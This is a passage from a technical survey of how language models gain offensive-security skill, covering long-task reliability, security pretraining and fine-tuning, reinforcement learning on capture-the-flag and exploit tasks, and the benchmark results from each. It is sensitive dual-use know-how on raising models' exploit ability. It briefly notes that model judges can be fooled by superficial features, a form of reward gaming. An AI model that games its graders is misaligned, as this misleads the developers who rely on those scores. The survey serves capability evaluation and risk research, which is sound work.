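This could explain why models with similar scores on CyberGym, where the task ends once the program crashes, score far apart on ExploitGym. But a general lack of reliability doesn't explain the gap for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 nearly ties with Fable 5 on DeepSWE's programming tasks, which are also long. It would have to be less reliable on the steps specific to exploits.

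The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real models. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

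Accuracy at each step also fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, so the formula overestimates their success on long tasks. Models that reason before answering did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Recovering from errors can greatly improve a model's success on long tasks. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its success over 16 steps rises from 19% to 85%. *LEAD* (2026) found that breaking a long task into parts and checking a few steps ahead helped models correct errors before they spread. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through the MD5 checksum algorithm,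 where one wrong digit makes the result wrong, in a transcript of 196 steps, repeating the individual calculations to catch mistakes.

Failures can also share a cause. Suppose the 90% model fails at every step on the same tenth of targets, because they all have a defence it can't get past, and never fails on the others. It then completes 90% of the tasks, not 19%. More attempts would help a model that fails at random, but they wouldn't help this one with the remaining tenth.

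### Security skill or stamina

A model that stops halfway through a simulated network attack may have met an obstacle it doesn't know how to overcome, or it may have lost track of what it was doing. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle code generation or network analysis well in isolation but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. A low score on a long attack can therefore come from a weakness unrelated to security.

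GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of "The Last Ones". It seems more likely that the model lacked a necessary skill than that its performance gradually declined during the task, though AISI leaves both explanations open.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of the ten attempts that UK AISI / CAISI ran on the same network, which is a little more informative. The model must have had every skill that its successful route required, and at least some of its failures come from not using those skills reliably. If the attack's 32 steps were independent and equally hard, one success in ten would imply 93% reliability per step. The best American models succeeded about two times in three, which would imply almost 99%.

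To distinguish a lack of skill from trouble with long tasks, researchers could start a model at the step where it usually stalls and give it a short summary of everything achieved up to that point. If it then gets through easily, the length of the task was the problem. If it stalls again, it probably lacks the skill for that step.

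## What supervised training on security data changes

To teach a model a security skill it lacks, a developer can continue pretraining it on security text, such as vulnerability records and threat reports, or fine-tune it on example answers. Both methods have produced small specialist models that beat much larger general ones on some security tests. But most of those tests consist of questions about threats and weaknesses, which a model can answer without being able to attack or defend a system.

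### The loss and what it leaves out

Both methods use the same measure of error, called the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. For an example of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which makes the example's text more probable. Continued pretraining includes every token of a document in the loss, while fine-tuning usually includes only the tokens of the answer.

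The loss in supervised training measures only how well the model predicts the text of each example. It doesn't reward an equally good answer in different words, and it trains the model to reproduce wrong answers in the data as well as right ones. If an answer contains code, training doesn't run it to check that it works. The model also always continues from the example's text rather than its own output, so polished examples give it no practice in recovering from mistakes.

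Skills that don't appear in the examples don't affect the loss either. A model uses the same parameters for security, arithmetic and conversation, so a change that improves its security answers can damage its arithmetic without raising the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in general examples. If m is their share of the data, training then minimises:

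(1 − m) × security loss + m × general loss

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) reports an extreme case. Fine-tuning a 250-million-parameter model on mathematics alone cut its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 81.0% to 16.5% within 1,000 training steps. Such tests usually offer three answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score of half that suggests the model had often stopped answering in the expected form. Training on an equal mix of mathematics and sentence-pair examples raised the accuracy to 86.2% without reducing accuracy in mathematics, and a mix with just 6.2% sentence-pair examples was enough to prevent the collapse.

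That experiment mixed in examples of the skill it later tested. General data protects other skills less reliably. *CapTrack* (2026) studied models trained on legal material and found that adding general data reduced forgetting of some abilities but increased it for others.

### Pretraining on security text

Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They started each run from the same model and varied the training text.

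| Added text | Tokens | Change in combined security score |
|---|---|---|
| Curated security sources | 0.19 billion | +2.1% |
| Security pages filtered from the web | 2.57 billion | +11.5% |
| Both | 2.76 billion | +15.9% |

The web pages helped more than the curated sources, but they contained about 13 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. In another of the team's experiments, training on 0.23 billion tokens of web text without duplicates worked significantly better than training on the same number of tokens with duplicates left in.

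About half of the 15.9% improvement comes from one test, in which the model estimates how severe a vulnerability is. The combined score adds up the results of six other tests and subtracts the average error on this one. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points on the four multiple-choice tests, but by 8.7 points on CTIBench-RCM, in which the model reads a description of a known vulnerability and decides which of more than 900 standard types of weakness caused it.

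The extra pretraining also made the model worse at following instructions, because it tended to continue a prompt instead of answering it. After fine-tuning on 835 examples, it scored 7.9 out of 10 on a test of general conversation, compared with 8.3 for the original Llama. Yu and colleagues then merged its parameters with the original model's, which brought the score back to 8.3 and kept most of the security gains.

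### Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning

Cisco built its specialist from the base version of the same Llama model, first continuing its pretraining on 8 billion tokens of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage, fine-tuning on about two million answers with reasoning traces. Over a quarter of the answers concerned security, and about a third were solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning.

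Yang and colleagues also ran the merged Primus model in their own harness. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Primus (merged) | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM (type of weakness) | 53.1 | 66.5 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| CWE-Prediction (same task, recent records) | 47.3 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| CTIBench-MCQA (threat knowledge) | 60.7 | 60.4 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
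| CTI-Reasoning (linking several facts) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 41.1 | 64.3 |
| CyberMetric (security standards) | 85.1 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| SecBench (broad knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.5 | 88.8 |

The Cisco model is slightly better than GPT-5 at classifying weaknesses but far behind it on everything else in the table. It scores slightly below ordinary Llama on the last two tests. Primus clearly outperforms Llama only on the two classification tests.

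Contamination probably isn't the main reason for the Cisco model's high score on CTIBench-RCM, because its lead over Llama is just as large, at 23 points, on CWE-Prediction, which uses records from 2024 and 2025.

Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning. The model scored 69.5% on CTIBench-RCM after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added 5.8 points. An earlier Cisco model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, scored 70.4% after the same security pretraining, although its developers deliberately kept security material in its post-training to a minimum. The roughly half a million security answers in the newer model's fine-tuning may therefore have contributed less to its score than the pretraining did. The two models' post-training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

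Yang and colleagues checked for lost skills using ten general benchmarks.

| General benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 25.4 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 67.4 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 25.7 | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.2 | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 47.9 | 33.1 | 43.3 |
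| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.8 | – | 68.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 82.3 | 82.3 | 79.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.2 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (combining documents) | 49.6 | 24.4 | 60.5 |
| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 54.1 | 9.6 | 54.8 |

The final model is never more than 4.6 points below Llama, so it lost little by specialising. The scores in the middle column are much lower, even though most of the fine-tuning data was general. Yang and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to poor instruction-following rather than missing knowledge, and reinforcement learning largely reversed the drop.

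### CyberPal 2.0 and the form of the answers

In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) created IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models by fine-tuning four existing models on security questions and answers, without extra pretraining on security text. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Across nine security tests, the four fine-tuned models scored 7 to 14 percentage points higher on average than the versions their original developers had post-trained. Levi and colleagues ran no general benchmarks, so it isn't clear what general ability the models lost.

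IBM's 8-billion-parameter CyberPal scores 86.0% on CTIBench-RCM, 11 points higher than the score reported for Cisco's model. Much of that difference could come from the test conditions, because unmodified Qwen3-8B scores 63.3% in IBM's harness and 54.2% in Cisco's.

The choice of starting model matters as well. In IBM's tests, CyberPal averages 80.4%, while merged Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct both average 64.7%. Ordinary Qwen3-8B, with no security specialisation, averages 65.9%. Two specialists built on Llama were therefore no better overall than a newer general model of the same size. (IBM did not test Cisco's reasoning model.)

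Levi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on different versions of the data, with the same training budget for each, to find out which parts mattered.

| Training data | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B as released) | 65.2% |
| Original short answers | 68.6% |
| Answers rewritten in general-purpose formats | 70.0% |
| Answers rewritten in formats designed by experts, without web search | 71.1% |
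| Expert formats with web search | 72.7% |

The experts' formats set out the reasoning steps for each type of question, and the web searches supplied evidence for those steps. Rewriting the answers this way added 4.1 points, slightly more than the 3.4 points from introducing the original security data. Using a different language model for the rewriting changed the average by only 0.4 points.

The average combines some large gains and losses. Training on the full version instead of the original short answers raised the CTIBench-RCM score from 57.8% to 81.2%, but lowered the score on a test with deliberately confusing wrong options from 79.9% to 68.0%. Training data that improves a model on one security task can therefore make it worse at another.

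The choice of starting model had an even larger effect. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base produced an average of 76.0% on three tests, while the same recipe produced 66.5% when applied to the version Alibaba had already post-trained. This was a single small experiment, but it suggests that earlier post-training can make a model harder to specialise.

CyberPal's models improved most on tasks close to their training data, which drew on public databases that link vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack techniques. Scores rose by up to 31 points on CTIBench-RCM and 34 on a test of whether two entries in such databases are related. On CyberMetric, no model's score changed by more than 1.4 points. *MiST* (2026), which also trains models for security, warns that security benchmarks often use the same public records as the training data. Its developers removed about 3.8% of their candidate examples to limit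 the overlap.

The gains were much smaller on CyberSOCEval, whose questions are about full-length threat reports. The 8-billion-parameter model got 38.6% of questions completely right, down from 42.9%, although its partial-credit score rose. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 1.5 points, to 45.1%, while the general model GPT-4o scored 53.6%.

### Training on solved exercises

Identifying the weakness behind a vulnerability is very different from breaking into a system that has it. Two projects at Amazon trained models to solve capture-the-flag exercises, using records of solved exercises that include the commands, the computer's replies and the reasoning between them. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 9,464 records of simulated sessions. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only 486 records,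 all from exercises that a model had actually solved. Both projects fine-tuned Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 exercises.

| Exercises solved by Qwen3-32B | Before | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (school level) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

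Training on Cyber-Zero raised the number of solved exercises from 71 to 108. Training on CTF-Dojo raised it to 103 with about a twentieth as many records. CTF-Dojo's checked solutions may well be more useful per record than Cyber-Zero's simulated ones, but the two datasets also covered different exercises and came partly from different models.

Zhuo and colleagues found that training on a wider range of exercises helped. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% of InterCode-CTF before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero exercises, and 73.6% after training on all of them. Training on three solutions to each exercise instead of one also raised the same model's score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%. Both changes increased the total number of training records, so neither experiment shows that variety matters apart from quantity.

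In CTF-Dojo, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost linearly as the number of training records grew to 486. The improvement must slow eventually, since at that rate the score would pass 100% by 4,000 records. Very small training sets did little for the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.1% before fine-tuning and 19.8% after fine-tuning on 100 records.

A few hundred records changed the model's behaviour substantially, whereas the question-answering specialists needed hundreds of thousands of examples or billions of tokens of text. A likely explanation is that Qwen3 had already learned many of the techniques and the records trained it to apply them. But the records also followed the format of EnIGMA, the agent software on which the test harness was based, so part of the gain may come from issuing commands correctly rather than from new security skill.

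Training on security data can apparently restore skills that a model still has but can no longer use after specialising in another task. In Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had specialised in repairing code. The smaller one solved no security exercises, and its attempts showed that it was failing to follow basic instructions. After training on the Cyber-Zero records, it solved 16.7%, almost the same as a Qwen2.5 model of equal size that had never specialised in software (16.8%).

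Intensive training on one kind of programming work made the larger software specialist worse at security exercises. It could still follow instructions, but it solved 12.7% of the exercises, compared with 23.2% for its unspecialised counterpart.

### Whether coding data is enough

Meta's Code World Model is another test of whether coding skill carries over to security. Most models learn from code as written text. According to *CWM* (2025), this one also trained on records of code running, which show how variables change line by line in more than 120 million Python functions, and on 3 million records of agents working on software. It codes well for a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring 65.8% on SWE-Bench Verified when it could generate several candidate repairs and submit the best.

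Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model with three larger open-weight models on security tasks. An exercise counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

| Test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice security knowledge | 63.6% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| Cybench exercises solved, out of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
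| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| Exploits for compiled programs, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Code World Model performs about as well as the others or worse. Its training on code execution was evidently not enough to make it good at exploitation. All four models had trouble with long sequences of steps, guessed when they should have used debugging tools, and could not go beyond well-documented techniques.

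The code-behaviour data may still have helped with security. Qwen3-Coder has 15 times as many parameters as Meta's model, and Meta did not test a version of its model trained without the data. The records follow local variables in Python, while exploits for browsers and operating systems depend on how compiled programs use memory, which Python hides from the programmer. Records at that lower level might help more.

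The table also shows no sign that models that know more about attacks are better at carrying them out. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest knowledge score but solves the fewest Cybench exercises, while gpt-oss-120b has the lowest knowledge score and solves the most. The difference of four exercises could be chance.

### What a small specialist can take over

Small specialist models are best suited to narrow tasks that a company repeats thousands of times, such as assigning a weakness type to each new vulnerability or matching threat reports to known attack techniques. On the matching task, the smallest CyberPal model chose the right technique 82.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. Such models can also run on a company's own modest hardware, since quantisation to 8 bits lowered the scores of the two smaller CyberPal models by less than one point on average.

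It is less clear that a specialist is more accurate than a current general model, even on these tasks. Cisco's comparison used GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and IBM's used even older models such as o1. A company would need to run its own comparison before assuming a specialist is still more accurate.

Large models still do better on work that involves a lot of material or many linked facts. Levi and colleagues trained CyberPal on texts of at most about 8,000 tokens, so they left out CyberSOCEval's malware analysis, where a single report can take up to 128,000. On CTI-Reasoning, Cisco's specialist scores 23 points lower than GPT-5. In Zhang, Côté and colleagues' *DefenderBench* (2025), a mix of attack, defence and knowledge tasks, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 14 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

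Specialist models trained to carry out security tasks have fallen far behind general models. Cyber-Zero's best model solved 17.5% of Cybench in 2025, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small general model from 2026, solved at least 76% of nearly the same set in a different harness. Neither Amazon project tested its models on browser or kernel exploits, and their Cybench scores give little reason to expect they would succeed.

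## What reinforcement learning on tasks changes

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, including failed ones, instead of from finished solutions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, is the clearest public example of how much that stage can raise exploit scores.

### How the loop works

The model attempts a task, usually many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable before the model tries again. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task:

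advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on an earlier model in the series, describes a version of this method with 32 attempts per problem, each scored 1 or 0. If 4 of the 32 succeed, each success has an advantage of 2.6 and each failure −0.4. Training therefore reinforces each success much more strongly than it discourages each failure.

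If all 32 attempts fail, no attempt is better than any other and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 3% chance. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at making an occasional success reliable but rarely teaches a model something it never manages, which is one reason the base model and the earlier fine-tuning still matter.

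Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two kinds of training in nearly the same form. With p as the probability the model gives to an answer:

supervised loss = −average of ln p, over the example answers

reinforcement loss = −average of (advantage × ln p), over the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs in two ways. The model trains on its own answers, and a bad answer gets a negative weight, which makes the model less likely to give it in future.

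### Which skills can grow

Many security tasks suit this loop because a program can check the result, as with CyberGym's crash test or the hidden string in a capture-the-flag puzzle. The program can easily score thousands of attempts without judging the model's reasoning.

Other security work is harder to score. No simple program can decide whether a severity rating is sensible, whether a script is safe to run on a customer's site or whether a report is clear enough to act on. *GLM-5* describes using other models as judges for general tasks of this kind. Some of these judges are easy to fool with superficial features, and others give less consistent scores. The difficulty of scoring such work may help explain why models such as Mythos Preview improved so much at exploits without improving at every kind of judgement.

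The choice of tasks also determines which skills improve, because the model directly practices only those tasks. GLM-5's reasoning stage covered mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools. The next stage added more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, command-line tasks and difficult web searches. Security was not a separate category, though some of the software engineering tasks may well have involved fixing security flaws.

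The difficulty of the training problems matters as much as their subject. In mathematics and science, Z.ai kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. This filter removes problems the model has already mastered and problems that may have no solution.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai applied its existing post-training recipe to a larger and more varied set of environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example. In a machine learning engineer's working environment, the model had to find out why a training system was slow, speed it up, and prove that the output was as good as before. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that some tasks resemble several days of work by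 a senior engineer.

Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and, in some cases, write the scoring too. This risked rewarding bad work, so Z.ai used a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected both an unfinished one and an untouched environment.

The table shows how the scores changed. Terminal-Bench 3.0 is a harder successor to the command-line test on which the leading models score about the same. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions, and Agents' Last Exam gives an agent up to eight hours for each task. The percentages come from the *GLM-5.3* model card, with the ExploitGym counts converted to shares of 869 tasks.

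| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 2.1 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 3.3% | 12.1% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 1.3 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | 0.6 |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 0.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8% | 28.5% | 0.2 |

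Exploit development improved far more than academic question-answering. The two exploitation tests gave closely matching results, even though ExploitBench gives partial credit and ExploitGym doesn't, so the gain doesn't come only from partial credit for a few more early flags.

The exploit gains fall between those on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and DeepSWE, which both involve long software tasks. This is consistent with GLM-5.3 having improved at long technical tasks in general. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 gain is sensitive to small errors in GLM-5.2's score, though, because that score was only 4.6%. If GLM-5.2's true success rate were 8%, the gain would be 1.5.

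Agents' Last Exam is an exception to the pattern. Its tasks are also long, but GLM-5.3 completed only about five more of the 105 than GLM-5.2. With so few tasks, the true gain could be considerably larger or close to zero. Practice on long software tasks may not have improved the model equally on all long tasks.

Scientific knowledge barely changed, if at all, between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. DeepLearning.AI's article reports a GPQA Diamond score of 91.7% for GLM-5.3, and CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2. These scores are too close to the maximum to show a small improvement, so the gain of 0.3 on Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence. That gain may still overstate the change in knowledge, because the model had tools and could have become better at using them.

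### What "emergent" means for GLM-5.3

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's security ability emergent, although it specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. In machine learning, "emergent" often suggests that a skill appeared without anyone training for it. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 practised security tasks in controlled environments, and DeepLearning.AI's article says Z.ai deliberately added data and environments that rewarded finding flaws.

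KrASIA, by contrast, reports that GLM-5.3 is not a dedicated security model and that, according to Z.ai, its security abilities appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning across longer and more varied software tasks. Both accounts can be true if security was one part of a much larger mix of training tasks, but Z.ai has not published the proportions.

There is a stronger case for calling exploit development emergent. DeepLearning.AI's article says that Z.ai aimed to improve vulnerability discovery, that the gains in exploit building went beyond this goal, and that the company did not intend to more than double the ExploitBench score. But the same article attributes the gain to the model pursuing "available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities". If some training environments rewarded exploits, the model was being trained in exploit development, even if Z.ai did not intend this.

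Z.ai seems to use "emergent" to express surprise at the size of the improvement, since the model card says that security ability developed faster than expected. The word can't mean that the ability was entirely new, because GLM-5.2 already captured about a quarter of the ExploitBench flags.

Oddly, scores on CyberGym, the test closest to what Z.ai was aiming for, rose by only 0.5 in log-odds, while scores on the exploitation tests rose by 1.3 to 1.4. One possible reason is that GLM-5.2 could already reproduce most of the easier flaws, and the rest are unusually hard. Another is that CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, so it may miss much of the improvement in finding flaws without help.

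### By-product or result of practice

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known claim that models gain security skill as a by-product. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its security abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

AISI considered the same possibility after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but news reports differ on how firmly it stated this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees a trend of attack skills increasingly arising from general progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports only a conditional warning that further increases could follow quickly if attack skills are a by-product of that progress. This warning doesn't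 establish where GPT-5.5's skill came from.

The trends are consistent with security skill being a by-product of training on other tasks, such as software engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of security tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. For software engineering, AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's figures. The security estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so the two rates may be the same.

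But the trends would also be parallel if developers trained their models on more software tasks and more security tasks every year. At least one developer did train for security. According to the programming website CalcSnippets, OpenAI said it directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a model older than GPT-5.5, to identify software vulnerabilities.

The phrase "not explicitly trained" in Anthropic's statement describes the developer's aim, so the model may also have had some practice with security skills. A developer could assemble thousands of general programming tasks without targeting security, and the model would still learn from any that involved memory errors, debuggers or broken access checks.

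The by-product view is much more plausible in a weaker form, in which general skill at long technical work raises exploit ability and security practice adds to it. The strongest form implies that two models with equal coding ability will be about equally good at exploits, and Kimi K3 and Fable 5 are a counterexample.

GLM-5.3's results fit this weaker form but don't show how much each part contributed. If DeepSWE represents general progress, exploit skill rose about 1.5 times as much, and something else, such as security practice, must explain the difference. If Terminal-Bench 3.0 represents it, general progress was larger than the exploit gain, and there is nothing extra to explain. A developer could settle this by training the same base model twice with the same amount of practice, leaving every security task out of one run. The GLM-5.3 model card reports no such experiment.

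### Training gpt-oss on security puzzles

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran something close to the reverse experiment, adding security practice to a model that already had extensive general training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

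The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3, a closed model from the same year, matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. All the models scored zero on five simulated networks unless the testers gave them hints.

gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, so refusals could not have hidden a larger gain. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

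Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out a long task and had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Training on 264 puzzles apparently did little to correct these weaknesses in a model that already had a great deal of general practice.

This result supports part of the by-product view, since better general skill would probably have helped gpt-oss more than extra security puzzles did. It doesn't show that security practice is useless, because the challenges were few, leaned toward cryptography and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what a larger and more varied collection could do.

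Amazon's CTF-Dojo project, by contrast, raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by about ten percentage points by training it on a few hundred solved exercises. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, while Qwen3 could still learn this from the exercises, along with security skills.

GLM-5.3 received both kinds of practice at once, on a much larger scale. A model that can stay on track through a long task is more likely to reach a successful exploit during training, and training can then reinforce each success. That could explain why security practice worked better for GLM-5.3 than for gpt-oss, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

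### Gains outside the training subject

Controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning in one subject can improve a model in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B that had the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, they used the same problems and rewarded only a right answer.

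| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
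| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both methods made the model better at mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved its scores on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same general pattern across sizes and families. Those models differed in many ways besides training method, so the controlled experiment is the stronger evidence.

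As with Cisco's security model, the low scores after supervised fine-tuning, especially the 2.3% on HaluEval, probably reflect trouble following instructions as well as lost knowledge.

After reinforcement learning, the model's average score on four mathematics tests had risen by 1.1 in log-odds, but the gains transferred only partly to programming, which rose by 0.5, and science, which rose by 0.6. If practice at software engineering carried over to exploits in the same proportion, DeepSWE's gain of 0.9 would predict an exploit gain of less than 0.5 for GLM-5.3, not 1.3. This is only a rough guide, because Huan and colleagues did not test security, and mathematics and programming may be more or less closely related than programming and exploit development.

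### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and tried dozens of settings for each. When they compared each method's best results, reinforcement learning kept far more of the model's earlier skills for the same performance on the new task.

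They explain this by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p before × ln(p before / p after)

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the model initially gives A more often. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so the model can stop giving wrong answers while still giving A more often than B. If all the supervised examples use B, supervised fine-tuning has to make B the more common answer.

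| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct) | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| Answer B (correct) | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Divergence from the starting model | – | 0.4 | 2.7 |

Both trained models in this made-up example are right 99% of the time, but one has moved more than six times as far from its starting point. The extra movement doesn't help with the new task and may disturb other skills that depend on the same parameters.

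Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many solutions were equally good. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

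They then calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause more forgetting, but its examples usually come from outside the model and are chosen without regard to which answers the model is already likely to give.

Later studies complicate the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied a Qwen model of the same size and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind its earlier skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly. It also found that divergence in the model's answers does not fully predict forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that correct examples can still cause forgetting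 if training also fits the incidental style of their answers.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from the settings researchers chose. Using smaller updates to train a Qwen model on software tool use lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points, equivalent to one question on a 97-question test, but left its score on a broad set of earlier skills 9.27 points higher. In an experiment with a Llama model, carefully tuned supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot essentially nothing.

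The disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues is unresolved, since they also tried many settings and still found reinforcement learning ahead. But smaller updates probably keep a model closer to its starting point, so Joshi and colleagues may have found another way to get the same protection. A company that fine-tunes its own security model should test general skills while choosing the settings, because the version with the best security score may have lost far more of them than a version that scores one point lower.

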